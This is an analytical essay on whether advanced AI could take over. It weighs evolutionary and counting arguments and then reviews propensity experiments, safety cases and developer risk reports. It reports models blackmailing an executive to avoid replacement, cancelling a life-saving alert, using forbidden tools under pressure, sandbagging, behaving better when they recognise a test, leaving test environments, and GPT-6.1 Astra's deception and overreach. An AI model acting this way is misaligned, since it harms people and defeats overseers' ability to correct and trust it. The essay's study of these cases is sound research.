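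These examples show that misalignment happens, but not that it becomes catastrophic. To predict extinction, we would need to know how misalignment changes as systems become more capable.

### The argument from natural selection

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that the errors become much worse, and their main evidence is biological evolution. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter and reproduce. Modern squirrels simply want to hide nuts, because that urge was much easier to evolve than a desire to pass on their genes and a plan for doing so. Natural selection could in principle have produced the desire and the plan, but they would have required a brain that understood winter, food and mating, and the ancestors of squirrels had to survive many winters before any such brain existed.

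Human desires have a similar history. A taste for sugar used to lead people to nutritious food, and a desire for sex used to lead to children. Both desires were proxies that correlated with reproductive success in the conditions of the time. Then people became intelligent enough to change those conditions. They made sweets that damage their health and contraceptives that separate sex from reproduction, and they use both knowing what natural selection favored.

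Gradient descent also selects mechanisms for the behavior they produce, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to give AI systems proxies of their own. These proxies would produce helpful behavior in training, but a superintelligence would have many more options and could satisfy its proxies in ways unrelated to helping anyone. They think it would then pursue something that looked pointless to us, and that our extinction would be a side effect.

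*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that most people still want children, and usually their own genetic children. If evolution's objective has survived so much technological change, perhaps the objectives of AI developers could too. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people want families, not copies of their DNA. A man who cared only about spreading his genes would pay to donate sperm, but sperm banks have to pay their donors. They also expect that most parents would eventually choose a safe treatment that replaced all of a child's DNA with something that prevented every disease.

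People probably don't aim at reproductive success as such. But *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates this modest claim from the much more controversial one that a future run by an AI would be bad if the AI valued goodness only as much as people value reproductive success. Whether it would be bad depends on how closely the AI's proxy goals match what people care about, and evolution is only one example of how well proxies match their target.

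The comparison also has important weaknesses, because nobody planned what squirrels would want, while developers can examine a system's behavior, change its training and try again. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* therefore compares training to the breeding of dogs, which adapted to the environments that people made for them. Breeding is closer to how developers work, but dog breeders have never worked with animals more intelligent than themselves.

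The other weakness is the order of events. Squirrels needed to hide nuts before they could understand winter, whereas a language model learns what helpfulness and honesty are by reading, before its developers train it to be helpful and honest. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the model already has the concept of following instructions by then, so it takes little further training to make the model act on it. The post cites research in which models trained to follow instructions on narrow tasks, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in other languages and in programming. So training may not have to rely on a crude proxy, but it could still teach the model to act on the wrong concept, such as pleasing people, which the model has also learned about from reading.

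### Does understanding human values help?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told only to cure cancer as quickly as possible, so it gives every living person tumors to test its drugs. Thorstad thinks a system that did this would have to be remarkably ignorant of what people mean by their instructions. He cites the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who stress that language models have a consistently high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad gave Russell's instruction to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

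Thorstad similarly argues that a system trained on text about nearly every area of human life has much less room to misunderstand what its developers want than an agent that has only ever played one simple game. The game-playing agent may well learn a misgeneralised goal, such as collecting keys and ignoring chests, but any current language model could explain why that would be a mistake.

This is a strong reply to the old fear that an AI would follow its instructions too literally. It is weaker as a prediction of what a system will want, since a system can know what people value without valuing it, as a confidence trickster does. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, although the same chatbots could explain, when asked, that doing so is harmful. The example shows that a correct answer to a moral question is limited evidence about conduct. It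 doesn't prove that the chatbots had some other goal, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow, a chatbot may have had trouble applying that knowledge many hours into a conversation. GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad about what it would do is also limited evidence, since it had no means of infecting anyone when it gave that answer.

### Behavior before and after a system has power

Yudkowsky and Soares think even good conduct is weak evidence when a system lacks the power to do otherwise. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes a passage in which they imagine someone deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. Bob is first tested as mock dictator of a town, where he behaves well, but the townspeople could have beaten him up if he hadn't. As a real dictator, he would have a different kind of option, such as using the army to intimidate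 parliament.

How much a test can show depends on how often a system with the wrong goals would pass it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we initially give a system a 50% chance of having the intended goals, and that a system with those goals behaves well in testing 99% of the time. The table shows the chance that the system has the intended goals if it behaves well in testing.

| Chance that a system with the wrong goals behaves well in testing | Chance that a system that behaved well has the intended goals |
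|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 99% | 50% |

A system with the wrong goals could still behave well for two reasons. It might recognise the test and behave well on purpose, as Bob might. Or, like the agent that wanted keys, it might not be trying to deceive anyone, but might never have met the circumstances in which its goals would make it behave badly.

Researchers could try to predict a system's goals by examining its internal workings. They might learn to recognise the state it would be in if it believed it could take over, then create that state in the laboratory and see how it acts. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this depends on a theory of how the system thinks. The system may change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, and nobody could test the theory on the superintelligence without giving it a real opportunity to take over.

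### Can developers correct mistakes along the way?

A critic in the same discussion expects AI systems to gain responsibility gradually. In the analogy, there would be many Bobs, and they would work as interns, junior employees and managers before any of them governed a town or a country. The critic finds it highly unlikely that all of them would seem perfectly helpful until they could take over, because they would have to hide their intentions flawlessly while still making mistakes at everything else. On this view, humanity would fail only after missing many chances to catch the problem.

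Suppose a system is equally likely to have the intended goals or the wrong ones. If it has the wrong goals, it has a 90% chance of passing any one test, so its chance of passing ten independent tests is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it has the intended goals, it has a 90% chance of passing all ten. A perfect record therefore raises the chance that its goals are right from 50% to about 72%. But the results might not be independent. If a system with the wrong goals passes because it understands that it would lose if it acted on them now, it will pass every test for the same reason, and ten tests provide little more evidence than one.

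Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2026 post, *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Commenters there concluded that both sides expect researchers to learn something from weaker systems but disagree about whether they will learn enough. One of the post's comparisons is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. France had learned a great deal from that war, but when the line failed in 1940, the country fell and could not try again. One commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt at its plan, and succeeded. Having only one attempt makes failure permanent, but the likelihood of failure depends on how well earlier experience carries over.

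*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes developing AI in steps, so that no system has to align one much more intelligent than itself. Developers would first build systems they could trust with research tasks that take a human expert about 12 months. Those systems would build others that could be trusted with 24-month tasks, and so on. The first systems would only need to follow instructions on tasks close to those in their training. They wouldn't have to be trustworthy with unlimited power, as few people would be, in the post's view.

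The plan's success depends on whether errors grow or shrink as one system hands over to the next. Suppose there are 20 handovers. If each has a 1% chance of a serious error that nobody catches, the chance of completing them all without one is about 82%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 36%. But if the chance of error starts at 5% and halves with every handover, because better systems are better at finding errors, the chance of success is about 90%. The post expresses hope for something like this last case, in which partly aligned systems build better aligned ones.

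Its critics think the early steps are the problem. A program can check whether an AI altered the tests to cheat on a programming task, but checking whether a proposed alignment method works is much harder. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also from the supplement, argues that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. One commenter recalls an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because this was easier than holding one and the human graders couldn't see the difference. If an AI's research only had to convince its overseers, the research might be wrong in ways they wouldn't notice.

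### Does ignorance of a goal make it random?

Some pessimists would reply that we can expect the worst without knowing a system's goals. They argue that very few of the goals that fit a system's training would leave people alive if the system pursued them with great power, so it will probably have a goal that wouldn't. Researchers call this a counting argument. Yudkowsky and Soares use reasoning of this kind when they write that people could not survive the results of most possible goals related to playing a friendly role.

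It resembles Thorstad's example of the old lady, who would have been in danger under most ways of shuffling his values. Counting possibilities gives a probability only if they are about equally likely, and not knowing which is true doesn't make them equally likely. For example, the last digit of 139!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139, must be 0 because one of those numbers is 10. Someone who had never thought about it might give each digit a 10% chance.

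Counting possibilities also leads to bad predictions about neural networks. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now has to label 1,000 new photographs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, all logically consistent with the training photographs, and fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁰ of these gets at least 900 labels right. Good networks routinely get that many right, because training makes some ways of generalizing from the examples much more likely than others. In 2024, the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar comparison to criticize the argument that AI systems will probably scheme against people because so many different goals would give them a reason to.

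This objection removes a reason to expect bad goals but gives no reason to expect good ones. Training also favored some goals over others when the agent learned to value keys. A counting argument can still be useful if there is independent reason to think training is equally likely to produce any of the remaining goals, as Krakovna and Kramar assumed. Otherwise, we need evidence about which goals training favors.

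### What uncertainty does to confident forecasts

According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Yudkowsky thinks an AI takeover is more than 98% likely, and he and Soares compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt. Their forecast is another prediction of a result without the steps that lead to it. But we could predict Kasparov's victory because we knew his goal. To predict extinction without knowing the AI's goal, we would have to show that nearly all the goals training might produce lead to extinction. According to the post, the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are compatible with any chance of takeover between 10% and 90%.

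A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. If a catastrophe requires a bad answer to all three, a 98% forecast of catastrophe requires an average confidence above 99% in each.

One commenter on the post replied that a question can seem open just because a person hasn't seen the argument that settles it, and gave the last digit of 139! as an example. That is possible, but anyone can check the arithmetic in a few seconds, while many specialists who have studied the argument about AI remain unconvinced.

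Forecasts of safety face the same difficulty. A developer who is sure that a helpful model will stay helpful after it becomes powerful is also predicting the effects of goals that nobody has directly observed, in conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose someone is 80% sure that training reliably produces the intended goals, and thinks the chance of a takeover is 1% if it does and 50% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate should be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or nearly 11%. A pessimist who is 80% convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares, and puts the chance at 98% if they are right and 10% if they are wrong, should arrive at about 80%. The optimist's estimate would fall below 2% only if they were about 98% sure that training works, and the pessimist's would exceed 97% only if they were almost 99% sure that Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

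## What do tests of present systems show about what they would do?

Researchers can give a present AI system a choice and record what it does, which can slightly reduce the uncertainty about what more powerful systems would do.

A capability test and a propensity test can involve the same act. To test whether a model can break into a server, a researcher tells it to do so, gives it good tools and counts its successes. To test whether it would, the researcher gives it a different job that a break-in would make easier, and leaves the choice to the model. A refusal is a valid result in the propensity test, but it spoils the capability test because the model wasn't trying. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse. A model that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate people may do badly on a persuasion test, and someone who saw only the score might conclude that it lacked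 the skill.

### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

More ability is never a disadvantage in a test, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes a system that prefers red things and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the preference would have to be much stronger to cause the same mistake.

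The usual model of a capability has a single threshold:

P(success) = σ(*a* × (θ − *b*))

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) climbs from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when *x* is 0, so a system whose ability exactly matches the difficulty succeeds half the time. For a propensity, the paper uses a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u*:

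P(success) = *K* × σ(*a* × (θ − *l*)) × σ(*a* × (*u* − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency. *K* scales the result so that the chance of success is 100% midway between the bounds and about 50% at either bound. If a tendency can never be too strong, the upper bound *u* is infinite and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

The paper's example is the earlier choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 wins the most on average. On a scale of risk aversion from −3 (reckless) to 3 (extremely cautious), the bounds for this question are −3 and 1. Only a very reckless system would choose the 1% chance of $500, but a slightly cautious one might settle for the certain $10.

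The table uses both formulas with a basic slope of 1, which rises to about 1.65 after the paper's adjustment for the distance between the bounds.

| Level, θ | Chance of success if θ is an ability and the threshold is −3 | Chance of success if θ is risk aversion and the bounds are −3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 16% | 17% |
| −3 | 50% | 54% |
| −1 | 96% | 100% |
| 1 | More than 99% | 54% |
| 3 | More than 99% | 4% |

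To place a real model on the scale, the researchers gave it about 250 easy questions and found the value of θ that made its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Without special instructions, GPT-4o scored −1.34, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.10. With these values and the same slope, the formula gives GPT-4o a 99% chance of choosing the right gamble, Llama 3.2 a 63% chance and the DeepSeek model a 49% chance. Llama 3.2 and the DeepSeek model would tend to fail for opposite reasons, which a plain accuracy score would not show.

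The researchers then used written instructions to push 12 models toward seven levels of four tendencies: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and willingness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. For most combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the requested level and the measured level was at least 0.9. The exceptions included GPT-4o on introversion, with a moderate correlation of 0.60.

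That is encouraging for the method, since the measurements changed when they should have. But if a paragraph of instructions can reverse a tendency, the tendency depends on the instructions as well as the model. A test under one set of instructions may therefore not predict well how the same model will act under another.

Knowing a model's propensities also helped slightly in predicting which questions it would get right. The researchers trained a program to make these predictions and measured how often it ranked a question the model got right above one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. On a set of questions where admitting ignorance was sometimes the only correct answer, using propensities as well as capabilities raised the program's average score from about 67% to 69% for models with neutral instructions. On six existing benchmarks, including a law school admission test, the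 gain was 1.9 percentage points when the program had not trained on the benchmark being tested, and close to zero when it had. Exam questions mostly depend on ability, so a small gain is unsurprising. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but they did not test this.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies, with 8,376 multiple-choice questions set in high-risk situations. The tendencies range from altruism to Machiavellianism, and two of them concern power: needing personal impact or control, and seeing control over people or resources as desirable in itself. GPT-4o wrote each question to fit a particular pair of bounds, and GPT-5.1 then estimated the bounds without seeing the intended ones. The estimates matched the intended bounds exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both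 bounds were within one level for 83.2%.

These figures show only that the questions are fairly consistent with the descriptions they came from. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to measure any model, and they point out that no independent truth exists about the right bounds. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may agree because they share similar tendencies. For a similar reason, Carro and colleagues advise against using a model to judge another from the same family.

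Such a battery may also be of limited use for studying takeover. Each question has one option that serves a stated goal and another that expresses the tendency at the goal's expense. In the scoring guide for cooperativeness, a system at level 0 cooperates when that helps with its task and declines when it doesn't. If the questions about power work the same way, a system that took power whenever this served its goal, and never otherwise, would look perfectly unbiased. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of power-seeking, so a low score for loving power would be little evidence that a system lacks it.

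### Experiments on harmful choices

Other researchers have built scenarios in which doing harm would help a model reach its goal. The best known are in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published. It tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at invented firms. In the main scenario, the model has a goal that conflicts with the company's new direction. It reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon with a model that doesn't share its goal, and that the same executive is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

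The researchers varied the scenario to find out what caused this. Either a conflict over goals or a threat of replacement was enough on its own to produce harmful behavior in some models. When they removed both, the behavior almost disappeared. Direct instructions against it made it less common but didn't eliminate it. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, which is further evidence that a model can give the right moral answer and not act on it.

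In a more extreme scenario, the executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. An automatic alert will summon help unless the model cancels it, which it is allowed to do only for false alarms. Most of the models in this experiment canceled the alert in at least some runs. In the terms used earlier, this is killing as a means. But the scenario involves only one person, and the researchers deliberately made it very artificial. A model that would cancel the alert might still be unwilling to harm people on any larger scale.

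PropensityBench used many more scenarios and applied pressure more gradually. Its 5,874 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading copies of itself). A model gets a task, a safe tool and a tool that it must not use. The safe tool keeps failing while messages raise the pressure, for example by shortening a deadline or threatening the model's resources. None of the tools has real effects. On average, the 12 models tried to use the forbidden tool in about 19% of scenarios without pressure and 47% with it. Rates under pressure ranged from about 10% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safe conduct had little to do with general capability. When the researchers gave the dangerous tools harmless-sounding names but still described what they did, the average under pressure rose to about 64%, which suggests that some of the restraint was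 a reaction to alarming words.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested models for instrumental goals, which are goals pursued because they help achieve others. Its test, InstrumentalEval, gives a model written tasks in which it could avoid shutdown, copy itself or hide what it is doing, and another model judges the answers. Models trained mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, showed such behavior in about 43% of cases, compared with about 21% for models trained mainly on people's ratings. This fits the idea that training a system to achieve results makes it more likely to pursue instrumental goals. But the two groups also differed in other ways, and a model that writes about copying itself may not be able to do it.

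All three experiments are evidence against the view that today's language models never treat their own survival or forbidden methods as useful. They are also evidence against the view that every capable agent will do so, because models of similar ability behaved very differently.

### Contrived scenes and suspicious models

Critics object that these scenes are contrived. In the blackmail experiment, the model has only a few emails to read, which contain both a threat to it and an ideal way to remove that threat. A model that has learned from thousands of thrillers may continue the story as a thriller would. Lynch and colleagues accept that the scenes are artificial, and said in 2025 that they knew of no such behavior in real use.

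How much this matters depends on what the experiment is meant to prove. One harmful choice in a strange situation is enough to refute the claim that a model would never make such a choice. But it doesn't show how common such choices would be in ordinary situations, so the 96% isn't a forecast of how often office assistants will blackmail their managers.

One result is also hard to explain as the model playing along with a story. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test. We would expect the opposite if it had been treating the scene as fiction. This wasn't a controlled comparison, though, because the model's own conclusions determined which group each run fell into, and what it wrote may not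 reflect what guided its choice.

The same figures make good behavior in tests hard to interpret. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its test results will be better than its conduct elsewhere. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Either better training or greater awareness of being evaluated would explain the improvement.

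*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a third possibility, that training simply taught the models to do well on the published alignment tests. A model could learn to do this without suspecting that any particular task is a test, just as a student can learn to answer exam questions on a subject without understanding it. Cotra thinks there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control.

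Researchers can try to separate these explanations by looking inside the model. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic found patterns of internal activity associated with recognizing a test and weakened them. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the scenes, so its awareness of tests explained part of its good behavior. But the method is limited by how well researchers understand those patterns, and changing them may also affect other things the model does.

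### How much depends on the wording?

A test score can also depend on how the researcher phrased the question. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is not a direct measurement but an inference that requires a theory of what is behind it. Their point is about capability, but it applies equally to propensity. Simplifying their equation, we can write

score = true level + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

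Asking the same question many times removes only the random error. Suppose a model does something harmful 10% of the time, averaged over all the natural ways of describing a situation, but 40% of the time with the one description a researcher happened to choose. After 1,000 runs, the researcher will report about 40%, with a margin of error of around three percentage points. Despite that small margin, the figure will be about 30 points too high as an estimate of the model's general tendency.

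The effect of instructions can be much larger than that. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) used InstrumentalEval to test a version of the open model Qwen3. The model showed instrumental behavior in 81.7% of cases when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and in 2.8% when a short addition discouraged it. Neither rate is the model's true propensity. The low rate gives some reason for optimism, because a short instruction nearly eliminated the behavior, but a careless or malicious user could bring it back just as easily.

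Using many scenes and wordings, as PropensityBench does, is a good answer to this objection. It gives an average over a stated range of situations, and the variation around that average is also informative. The average leaves out any situations that nobody thought to include.

Even a varied test can miss rare behavior. If a model does nothing harmful in 300 independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that it acts harmfully in fewer than 1% of such situations, because a model with a 1% rate would pass all 300 trials only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But a model with a rate of one in 10,000 would pass about 97% of the time, and would then act harmfully about 100 times in a million similar situations. Developers can run far more trials, and their records of ordinary use cover still more situations. This extra data helps with common kinds of misconduct, but it can't include real chances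 to seize power.

### Good conduct without a chance of power

Present systems are in the position of Bob, the mock dictator, because they have little or no chance of taking over. Researchers can stage an opportunity that looks much better than any real one, but the system may doubt that the opportunity is real.

The earlier rule for attacking shows how much this doubt matters. An agent attacks when its chance of winning, *p*, exceeds the value it puts on peace, *d*, on a scale where victory is worth 1 and defeat 0. Now let *r* be the probability it gives to the opportunity being real. If the opportunity is staged, an attack fails and the agent gets nothing. If the agent does nothing, it keeps *d* in either case. It therefore attacks only if

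*r* × *p* > *d*

Suppose an agent values peace at 0.6 and sees an opportunity to attack with a 95% chance of success. It attacks only if it is more than 63% sure that the opportunity is real. It would not attack in a thousand tests that left it 50% sure, but it would attack in the first situation that made it more than 63% sure.

The same doubt can protect people, because an agent that can't tell real opportunities from staged ones will pass up both. Regular tests give it a reason to stay doubtful. This protection should weaken as systems get better at telling the difference. It would also weaken if a system gained so much control over its surroundings that nobody could plausibly be staging them.

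This calculation assumes an agent that weighs its chances, which present models may not do. They may have learned habits of honesty and restraint that they carry into new situations without considering whether misconduct would succeed. If so, thousands of observations of good conduct are much better evidence than the formula suggests, because there is no hidden plan for the tests to miss. But those habits would have formed in situations where people could correct the model. We don't know whether they would last in a situation where people couldn't, and a test in which people remain in control can't settle that.

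A system that knows it is being tested can also be less careful, if it thinks nothing it does there matters. During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In the four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), however, the models' instructions had described the setting as a simulation. Such conduct is evidence of how a system behaves when it is wrong about the stakes, not that it would knowingly harm people.

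### Inability and trustworthiness

Developers have to decide whether a system is safe enough to use despite these gaps. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the ways they could justify that decision. They could argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried (an inability argument), that safeguards would stop it (a control argument), or that it would not cause one even if it could (a trustworthiness argument).

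These correspond to the three factors in the formula for the risk that an AI system knowingly kills everyone: capability, opportunity and action. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 1% chance of having the necessary capability, a 50% chance of then getting past the safeguards, and a 20% chance of acting if it does. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If a more capable successor raises the first number to 90% and the others stay the same, the risk rises to 9%, even though the successor is equally trustworthy. An inability argument can therefore justify using today's system without giving any reason to trust the next one.

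Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines all three kinds of argument. It argues from inability that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and from trustworthiness that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment was known or appeared only in particular circumstances. For unknown misalignment across most situations, it rates the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work, so in that case its argument depends more on the first two claims.

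Four kinds of evidence support the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each alone supports a conclusion no stronger than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable, but they add little to one another if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists two possible shared weaknesses among the report's limitations: models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

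Inability arguments also depend partly on trust, because a model may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately does badly on a capability test and so looks less capable than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to hide an ability unless given a password. A little further training on good examples often restored the ability without the password. Sandbagging is therefore a smaller problem where researchers have good examples to train on, but they may have none for a task that people can't do themselves.

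### METR's review

In October 2026, the evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic's case that the risk from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

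Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process.

Their conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it is little help in predicting what a much more capable system would choose. It will also become outdated as capabilities grow, and they may be growing quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much greater access to the company's data, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. It still judged the risk of catastrophe from those models to be low.

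In a progress report that June, METR (2026) treated what agents could do separately from whether they would attempt harmful actions. It noted that agents could complete some programming tasks that take people weeks. Separately, it plotted incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond the user's boundaries. This lets researchers track propensities in real use as well as in staged tests, although the plot can include only incidents that someone has noticed.

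### A model that failed its alignment tests

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back for further directions. The company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The model was therefore capable enough to be useful, but OpenAI judged that it could not rely on how the model would use its abilities.

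OpenAI had already begun to use such tests before letting its own staff use a model. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, it described an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Testing before internal use matters because a system able to cause a catastrophe could do so from inside the company that built it.

These findings show that a leading developer, trying to produce a trustworthy model, got one with unintended tendencies. They also show that the developer's tests could detect at least some such tendencies before release, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of testing. But deception and overreach are far less serious than killing people, and the findings don't show that GPT-6.1 Astra would have sought power.

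When a model passes a test it previously failed, the pass is stronger evidence if developers found and removed the cause of the failure than if they kept changing the model until it passed, since some of those passes will be luck. For example, if a version with bad tendencies has a 20% chance of passing, and developers try five such versions, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It met the company's standards, which is stronger evidence if the company also used tests that played no part in training it.

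### The European code of practice

Regulators have begun to separate the same factors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. Capabilities, propensities and affordances are among the headings under which it lists possible sources of such risks. Capabilities include offensive hacking, long-term planning, self-replication and evading human oversight. Propensities include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, harmful resistance to changes in goals, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. Affordances, such as access to tools and infrastructure, correspond roughly to opportunity.

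This prevents a company from treating a list of dangerous abilities as a complete assessment, or from treating good behavior as proof that a model is harmless. But propensities are much harder to measure than capabilities. A developer can show that a model can hack a practice server by having it hack one. To measure power-seeking, the developer has to choose scenarios, wording and a scoring rule, and different choices can give very different results. Romero and colleagues cite the code as a reason to study propensities, and their test battery includes 216 questions on need for power. Nobody has yet shown that a model's answers to these questions predict what it does when it could gain power.
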